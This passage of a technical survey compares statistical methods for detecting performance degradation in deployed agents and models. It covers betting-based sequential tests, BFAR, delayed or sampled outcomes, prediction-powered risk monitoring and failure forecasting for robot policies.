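Podkopaev and Ramdas note that an operator can start a new test at every time-step and raise the alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then becomes a minimum average run length, as with e-detectors. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method for detecting such harmful changes, and its expected delay is shorter when the risk rises more.

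### Changes of unknown form

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the current risk instead of its average since deployment. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss at every step, given the past, is at most $\epsilon$. The data may change gradually, suddenly or repeatedly, and observations need not be independent.

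They use the wealth formula above and choose each bet from past losses. If $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of those losses, the bet is

$$\lambda = \frac{\hat\mu - \epsilon}{\hat\sigma^2 + (\hat\mu - \epsilon)^2},$$

but never below 0 or above $1/(2\epsilon)$. The gambler therefore stops betting whenever past losses average less than $\epsilon$, which protects the wealth during good periods. But if the average covers the whole history, a late change still causes a long delay. With $\epsilon = 0.10$ and the failure rates from the last example, the gambler would typically start betting again only after 500 bad episodes. If the average covers only the last 50 episodes, about 17 are enough. This does not affect the guarantee, because the bet still depends only on the past.

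Timans and colleagues tested the method on three streams of data, with $\epsilon$ and the permitted false alarm probability both at 10%. In one, an image classifier had to flag unfamiliar pictures as their share of the stream grew. The other two used satellite images from successive years and readings from a ship's turbine as its compressor wore out. The team monitored about 100 versions of each system, each with a different decision threshold, and repeated each experiment 50 times. The table gives average delays in time-steps for one observation per step and a window of 50 steps.

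| Stream | Plain running average | Versions with too many false alarms | Wealth process | Older wealth process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar pictures | 77 | 71% | 349 | 833 |
| Satellite images | 101 | 6% | 239 | 334 |
| Ship's turbine | 146 | 9% | 394 | 1,077 |

The plain running average raised an alarm as soon as it exceeded 10%, with no allowance for chance. It was the fastest, but its false alarm rate exceeded the limit for some versions of each system. The "older wealth process" is similar to the one used for some of Podkopaev and Ramdas's limits. Both wealth processes had the same guarantee, so the large difference in delay came from how they bet and accumulated evidence.

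Neither wealth process raised any false alarms in these experiments, although the limit allowed them in 10% of runs. The tests were therefore much stricter than the operator asked for, which must account for part of their delay. With ten observations per step, the delay for unfamiliar pictures fell from 349 steps to 176, but detection took five times as many observations.

Timans and colleagues also give a rough formula for the worst-case delay. With a constant bet, the delay grows in proportion to the time before the change, as it did for the lone gambler. A larger bet or a larger excess risk shortens the delay.

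### Models that adapt after deployment

Test-time adaptation repeatedly updates a prediction model on new inputs without giving it the correct answers. This can help when conditions change, but it can also ruin the model. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to such models. In the extended test, the running test risk is the average loss of a sequence of models, each evaluated on the data it received, and the monitor compares this average with the source risk of the original model.

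The monitor has no labels, so it uses the model's own uncertainty in place of the loss. Its guarantee assumes that uncertainty separates large losses from small ones well enough, and checking this requires labelled data from the new conditions. The next section covers monitoring with few or no labels.

Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a permitted false alarm probability of 20%. When they added severe noise to photographs, the alarm went off in fewer than 25 steps for all four methods. It did not go off on unaltered photographs, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance.

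The researchers also made a model adapt so fast that it put every picture in the same class. The monitor soon detected this collapse, even though it relied on the failing model's uncertainty. But for methods that adapt only a model's last layer, uncertainty was a poor substitute for the loss, and the alarm failed under severe changes until the researchers replaced uncertainty with another measure.

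Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays might still be too long where late detection has serious consequences. They suggest replacing the lifetime guarantee with a bound on the average run length.

### Stopping a failing run early

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies betting within a single run of a language-model agent. A separate model, the verifier, scores each action, and the monitor uses these scores to predict as early as possible whether the run will fail. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, so an alarm signals a failing run, not a change in the environment.

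The best wealth process here is the probability of the scores so far among failing runs, divided by their probability among successful ones. This ratio accounts for the dependence between scores, much as UDT does for rewards. But the monitor has to estimate these probabilities from data, and Ville's inequality then no longer justifies a threshold of $1/\alpha$.

Sadhuka and colleagues instead set the threshold almost as BFAR does. They record the highest value the estimated ratio reaches in each of a set of successful runs, and choose a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. They also set it higher than a simple quantile to allow for the limited number of runs. With 300 successful runs and a 5% limit, a simple quantile would be about the fifteenth highest maximum, but their method uses the ninth highest to be 95% sure that the true false alarm rate is below 5%. This guarantee requires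 at least 59 successful runs.

The same calculation would work for an alarm within a single episode of a fixed agent, with whole reference episodes as the runs. It needs many more reference episodes when the false alarm limit covers many episodes. For example, a limit of 5% per 50 episodes allows about 0.1% per episode, and being 95% sure that the alarm meets this limit takes about 3,000 reference episodes.

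In experiments with three agents and six datasets, the method controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than thresholds on the verifier's scores alone. On one dataset, stopping suspect runs early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while generating 80% as much text.

### Compared with BFAR

| | BFAR with UDT, PDT or MDT | Lifetime wealth process | E-detector |
|---|---|---|---|
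| Normal conditions | Independent episodes that resemble the reference dataset | Expected loss never above a set limit | The same, if built from the same bets |
| Limits on rewards | None | Usually a known range | Usually a known range |
| False alarms | At most $\alpha_0$ per $\tilde h$ episodes, supported by experiments | At most $\alpha$ ever, with proof | Minimum average run length, with proof |
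| Structure within the episode | Covariance of all time-steps | Ignored if each episode gives one loss | Ignored if each episode gives one loss |
| Delay after a long good record | Unaffected | Longer | Little affected |

An operator who has a firm requirement, such as a failure rate of at most 5%, can run a wealth process without a reference dataset, whereas BFAR always needs one. BFAR can also produce too many false alarms when successive episodes are correlated. With a wealth process, however, a change that leaves the expected loss within the limit does not count as degradation, even if it makes the agent more erratic.

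For rewards like the cheetah's, ignoring the structure within episodes may matter more than the type of guarantee. In the two-step episode from the section on weighting, the plain mean needed about 25 times as many episodes as UDT to detect a uniform fall in reward. A wealth process that bets on the total return ignores the same information.

An operator could combine the two approaches by restricting UDT's weighted sum to a fixed range, rescaling it to lie between 0 and 1, and betting on it after each episode. If the rewards were exactly normal with a known covariance matrix, the multiplier for each episode could instead be the likelihood ratio behind UDT, $f_A(x)/f_0(x)$, computed for a fall of a chosen size. This multiplier averages 1 when nothing has changed, and the monitor could update it in mid-episode. With real rewards and an estimated $\Sigma$, the average may exceed 1, in which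 case the guarantee fails. The operator could still find a threshold by running the process on resampled reference episodes, as in BFAR.

How these methods would compare on a real control task remains open. Greenberg and Mannor did not test a wealth process, and Podkopaev and Ramdas, Timans and colleagues, and Schirmer and colleagues did not include BFAR in their experiments. Those three groups also used mostly images as data and mostly prediction errors as losses, so the delays they report provide little evidence of how soon a wealth process would detect that a cheetah has slowed down.

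## When rewards are late, missing or slow to show the change

All the tests so far require the agent's rewards. A simulator computes a reward at every time-step, but people who operate a real agent may wait weeks to learn how well it did, or never find out. A delivery robot that leaves a parcel at a door gets no signal if a thief takes the parcel an hour later.

### How much of the reward the monitor sees

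Greenberg and Mannor work with a reward at every time-step, such as the cheetah's speed. If the operator instead gets a single number at the end of each episode, the covariance matrix reduces to one variance and UDT becomes the plain mean. The individual and sequential tests both still work, but the sequential test can no longer raise an alarm before an episode ends.

When people can check only a sample of episodes, both tests still work on that sample, but they take longer. Detecting a fall of half a standard deviation with 80% power takes 25 checked episodes, so if people check one episode in ten, the agent has to run for about 250 episodes.

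People must also choose the episodes they check at random. Suppose the delivery robot fails in 20% of its deliveries, half of the failures lead to a complaint, and staff check every delivery with a complaint and a tenth of the rest. About 58% of the checked deliveries will be failures. If a new app makes complaining easier and three quarters of the failures now lead to a complaint, that share rises to 66%, even though the robot performs as before.

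| What the monitor receives | Individual test | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| A reward at every time-step | Works, even on part of an episode | Works, and can raise an alarm in mid-episode |
| An outcome after each episode | Works on complete episodes | Works, but only between episodes |
| Outcomes for a random sample of episodes | Works on the checked episodes | Works, with a longer delay |
| No outcomes | Cannot test for degradation | Cannot test for degradation |

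### Outcomes that arrive late

Banks often don't learn that a card payment was fraudulent until the customer reports it days or weeks later, and in medicine the wait can last years. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait the "blind period".

If every outcome takes equally long to arrive, the wait adds to the detection delay but doesn't change the false alarm rate. A test that needs 10 episodes to detect a fall in reward will need 40 if each outcome arrives 30 episodes late.

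Delayed rewards are a bigger problem when bad outcomes take longer to appear than good ones. Suppose a fixed agent approves card payments, 2% of the approved payments are fraudulent, and half of the frauds are discovered within ten days. Payments from ten days ago will seem to have a fraud rate of 1%. The true rate would have to reach 4% before these payments looked as bad as the 2% in the reference dataset.

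Greenberg and Mannor handle unfinished episodes by cutting the reference episodes at the same time-step as the new data. A bank could do the same by comparing ten-day-old payments with what it knew about the reference payments after ten days. It would need to have recorded when each fraud report arrived, and the comparison would work only if customers kept reporting fraud at the same speed.

### Correcting many predictions with a few true outcomes

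When people can check only a few cases, another model can judge the rest. Its judgments may be wrong, but the checked cases show by how much. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* builds a sequential test, PPRM, on this idea. At each step it estimates the current risk as

$$\hat R = \eta\,\bar p_{\text{unchecked}} + \left(\bar y_{\text{checked}} - \eta\,\bar p_{\text{checked}}\right),$$

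where $\bar p$ is the average loss according to the judging model, $\bar y$ is the average true loss, and $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the model.

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 deliveries, a model classifies each as a success or failure from camera images, and people check 100 at random. The model flags 8% of the 900 unchecked deliveries as failures. Among the 100 checked deliveries, it flags 7, while people find those 7 and 5 more. With $\eta = 1$, the estimated failure rate is $8\% + (12\% - 7\%) = 13\%$. Its standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the 100 checks alone. Without the model, people would have to check about 190 deliveries to get the same precision.

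The estimate is correct on average however bad the model is, because the two terms that contain the model's judgments cancel out on average. This holds only if the checked cases are a random sample from the same conditions as the unchecked ones. A bad model can still make the estimate noisier, so PPRM sets $\eta$ according to how well the model's judgments matched the true outcomes in recent steps. If they were unrelated, $\eta$ shrinks towards zero.

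PPRM has the same lifetime guarantee as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which uses only true outcomes, and the guarantee requires no assumption about the judging model. The experiments set a lenient false alarm limit of 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

The experiments used one true outcome and 15 predicted ones per step. In one experiment, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, and its running test risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. PPRM raised the alarm at about step 760, and the test that used only true outcomes raised it at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor, which uses no true outcomes after deployment, raised no alarm. In another experiment, a language model received harder questions from step 200, and its risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. PPRM raised the alarm at about step 500, and the test that used only true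 outcomes at about step 530.

The predictions thus shortened the delay by 20% in the first experiment and 12% in the second. The alarm came earlier with better judges, at step 509 on average with the weakest of five language models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. When $\eta$ stayed at 1, the weakest judge brought almost no benefit over true outcomes alone.

PPRM needs at least one true outcome at every step. If people check cases only at every tenth step, the operator can't tell how accurate the judge was at the steps in between. The paper fills such gaps with Schirmer and colleagues' approach, which requires an assumption about how well a substitute signal tracks the true loss. An operator can often avoid this assumption by making the steps longer, for example by treating each week as one step and checking ten random deliveries from the whole week.

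### When nobody measures the outcome

Without any true outcomes, some degradations are impossible to detect. If a change does not alter the distribution of all the data the monitor receives, the monitor is exactly as likely to raise an alarm as before, so its power equals its false alarm rate however much data it collects. The thief who takes parcels after the robot has left causes a change of this kind.

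Solozobov saw the same limit in data on about 590,000 card transactions. He introduced artificial changes and withheld the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. In every monitoring window, a combination of signals that did not need outcomes detected the changes to the transactions' features. It did not detect changes that affected only which transactions were fraudulent. Fraudsters have a reason to cause this second kind of change, because they want their payments to look normal.

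A model's own confidence is not a safe replacement for outcomes either. One common method estimates accuracy from the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, but Solozobov warns that it typically overestimates performance when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

### Predicting that an episode will fail

When outcomes arrive only after each episode, a monitor can predict them from other signals. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a monitor, SFF, for robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. SFF keeps learning while the policy stays frozen.

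SFF uses the policy's internal activations, the numbers its network computes to choose an action. Several times per episode, a small second network turns them into a risk score, and an alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. After each episode, SFF refits the last layer of the small network using whether the robot succeeded. The refit pulls this layer towards its original version, so a few outcomes cannot change it much.

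The threshold $\tau$ moves only after successful episodes, because an alarm in a failing episode is not false. The rule is

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + 0.05\,(F - 0.1),$$

where $F$ is 1 if the alarm went off in the successful episode and 0 otherwise. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so in the long run about one successful episode in ten has a false alarm. After $N$ successes, the false alarm rate is guaranteed to be within $21/N$ of 10%. That means within about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes, but the guarantee says almost nothing after 100.

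Jadhav and colleagues measured how often a failing episode got a higher peak score than a successful episode of the same task, where 50% is chance. In simulation, failing robots kept trying until the time limit, so on one set of tasks a monitor that used only elapsed time would have flagged every failure with about 10% false alarms. They therefore compared scores only up to the length of the task's shortest successful episode.

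In four of five simulated test sets with changing light, objects, cameras and wear, SFF ranked failures better than an identical monitor that had stopped learning, by 2 to 5 percentage points. In a replay of 434 recorded runs of four policies on real robot arms, where the task or the policy version switched without warning, SFF scored 66% after a switch, compared with 54% for the monitor that had stopped learning. The two were level for the first ten runs after a switch, so SFF needed outcomes before it could help. The overall false alarm rate in simulation was just below the 10% target, but it rose to between 19% and 37% when the light and the objects changed together.

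These replays do not show how SFF would perform on a live robot. Each task had its own trained policy, so switching tasks also replaced the agent. In Greenberg and Mannor's setups, the agent stays fixed.

### A failing episode and a lasting fall

Predicting failures is a different problem from detecting degradation. If a robot normally fails in 20% of its episodes, a failure monitor should raise an alarm in each failing episode, but a sequential test for degradation should not raise one while the failure rate stays at 20%.

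Counting the failure monitor's alarms can miss degradation if the changed conditions also make the monitor less accurate. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of failing episodes and 10% of successful ones. With a failure rate of 20%, it raises an alarm in 24% of episodes. If the failure rate doubles to 40% but the monitor now flags only 40% of failures, and still 10% of successes, alarms fall slightly to 22% of episodes. Such a drop in detection is realistic. In one of Jadhav and colleagues' test sets, the monitor that had stopped learning flagged only 39% of failing episodes after the conditions had changed and settled, while SFF flagged 92%.

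Learning also makes SFF unsuitable as a test for lasting drops in performance, because it adapts to the new conditions. A sequential test must keep comparing new results with the old ones. But it needs the same outcomes that SFF learns from, so an operator can run both.

If the operator stops every episode that the failure monitor flags, the sequential test's data become biased. In the example, the monitor flags 240 of 1,000 episodes, and 160 of these would have failed. Only 40 of the 760 episodes that run to the end fail, so the failure rate appears to be 5% instead of 20%, and the robot will seem to have improved. One solution is to let a random half of the flagged episodes continue and count their outcomes twice, which restores the estimate to 20% on average. Jadhav and colleagues tried this for SFF's own learning, and its ranking hardly suffered. This solution is unacceptable for a car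 with a passenger, because half of the flagged drives would have to continue.

Losing half of the outcomes or receiving them five episodes late made no clear difference in simulation, but each reduced the benefit on the real runs, where outcomes were few. Reversing a random fifth of the outcomes lowered the score in every test set.

Misjudged outcomes weaken a test on success rates too. If people misjudge a fifth of all episodes, a real fall from 80% to 60% looks like a fall from 68% to 56%. Detecting it then takes about 93 episodes instead of 25, according to the formula for the individual test.

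### Does reward show a change too late?

Some researchers object to monitoring reward even when it is available immediately, because a policy may compensate for a fault for some time and reward often combines many events into one number. For example, a worn wheel may slip dozens of times before a delivery fails, so measuring the slipping directly can provide more evidence sooner.

*The Informational Cost of Agency* compares reward with a measure of how predictable the agent's interaction with its environment is. If $S$ is an observation, $A$ the action that follows and $S'$ the next observation, the measure is

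$$P = \frac{I(S,A;\,S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}.$$

The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain a quantity is, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing $S$ and $A$ reduces uncertainty about $S'$. The monitor tracks $P$ and three related quantities.

The researchers froze 21 HalfCheetah agents and tested each one under eight changes, such as stronger gravity, pushes to the body, and noise in the sensors or motors. The interaction monitor detected 89% of the 168 changes, with a median delay of 42 windows. Monitoring reward detected 44%, with a median delay of 184 windows. A new window began every 50 time-steps, so the median delay was about two episodes for the interaction monitor and nine for reward.

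The reward monitor in this comparison was weak. It took the unweighted mean of the rewards over 300 time-steps, less than a third of an episode, and judged each window separately instead of combining evidence from several episodes. When Greenberg and Mannor raised the force penalty in HalfCheetah, the unweighted mean did far worse than UDT. That was a different change, so one cannot calculate from it how UDT would have done here, but weighting the rewards and looking back over several episodes might have closed much of the gap.

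The interaction monitor was also more likely than the reward monitor to raise a false alarm. Every quantity had the same threshold, three standard deviations from its normal average, but the interaction monitor raised an alarm if any of its four quantities crossed it, while the reward monitor checked only one. After each change, the agent ran for 36 more episodes, enough for 120 windows that do not overlap. If the readings were normally distributed and nothing had changed, one quantity would cross its threshold at least once in about 28% of such runs, and at least one of four independent quantities would do so in about 73%. The four quantities are related, which lowers the second figure, but the study used overlapping windows and more of them, which raises both. The study counted the first crossing after the change as a detection, so chance crossings may have raised the detection rates and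 shortened the delays. It did not measure false alarms on separate unchanged runs.

It is fairer to compare reward with one quantity at a time. Each of the four quantities alone detected 69% to 73% of the changes, with median delays of 67 to 75 windows, still clearly better than plain reward. But this advantage may depend on the algorithm used to train the agents. The interaction measures responded more strongly than reward in agents trained with SAC, while all the signals were about equally sensitive in agents trained with PPO, where the monitor did better only because it combined four of them.

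### Short delays and noisy returns

A detection delay means little without the monitor's false-alarm rate. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, counted alarms both before and after the change. They trained two agents, a speaker that sees the colour of a goal and a listener that has to move to that goal, and changed the task after 20,000 episodes. In one scenario the landmarks got new colours, and in the other the reward was based on a different landmark. A statistical test compared the latest values of a signal with slightly earlier ones. The table gives averages over three runs per scenario.

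| Signal | Delay in episodes, new colours | Alarms before the change | Delay in episodes, new reward | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw returns | 4,178 (one run; two missed it) | 0.3 | 18,424 (one run; two missed it) | 0 |
| Average of the last 8 returns | 52 | 300 | 104 | 298 |
| Recent variability of that average | 262 | 8 | 251 | 11 |

The averaged returns have the shortest delays, 52 and 104 episodes, but these are not evidence of detection. With 300 alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67 episodes, an alarm would probably have come about that soon even without a change. The third signal raised an alarm only about once in 2,000 episodes before the change, so its delays of about 250 episodes probably reflect the change itself.

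Averaging probably caused many of the false alarms, because each average shares seven of its eight returns with the next, but the test's threshold assumes independent values. The agents' learning may also have triggered some early alarms, which would not happen with a frozen agent. A frozen agent's averages would still overlap, but a threshold set by simulating the whole procedure, as in BFAR, would account for this.

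### Signals that react to harmless changes

Even with matched false alarm rates, a monitor that uses a signal other than reward can raise alarms about harmless changes. In one of their simulated changes, Jadhav and colleagues made the walls blue. In one set of tasks, the robot failed in 13% of episodes with blue walls, compared with 17% without them. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images would probably react to the walls, although the robot did no worse. In another set, wear on the robot's fingers raised the failure rate from 12% to 38%. The wear is invisible in the camera images, so the same monitor could detect it only through its effects, such as a dropped object.

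A monitor can instead check whether the environment still responds to actions as it used to. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) proposed benchmarks for this problem that add changes of different kinds and strengths to common reinforcement learning environments. Its main detector is a neural network that learns to predict the process from its past. Large prediction errors suggest that the dynamics, the rules by which one state leads to the next, have changed.

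Later papers build on this work. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reconsiders how to evaluate such detectors, and *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) seeks to guarantee detection. *DEEDEE* (2025) aims for faster detection, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) introduces a benchmark framework.

A dynamics detector could reveal worn fingers on a robot before many episodes fail, and it doesn't need outcome data after deployment. But it also reacts to harmless changes. If a delivery robot's parcels become lighter, the robot speeds up faster than the detector predicts, and the detector raises an alarm even though deliveries improve.

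Greenberg and Mannor note that their tests work on any episodic signal, so an operator could apply them to prediction errors and look for a rise instead of a fall. BFAR could set the threshold, but alarms about lighter parcels would not count as false, as with the pendulum's shorter pole. The operator still needs outcomes to find out whether a change does harm. After an alarm from the fast signal, the operator can check more episodes and test their outcomes to decide whether performance has fallen. The operator should also keep checking some random episodes when the fast signal raises no alarm, since it may miss changes like the thief at the door.
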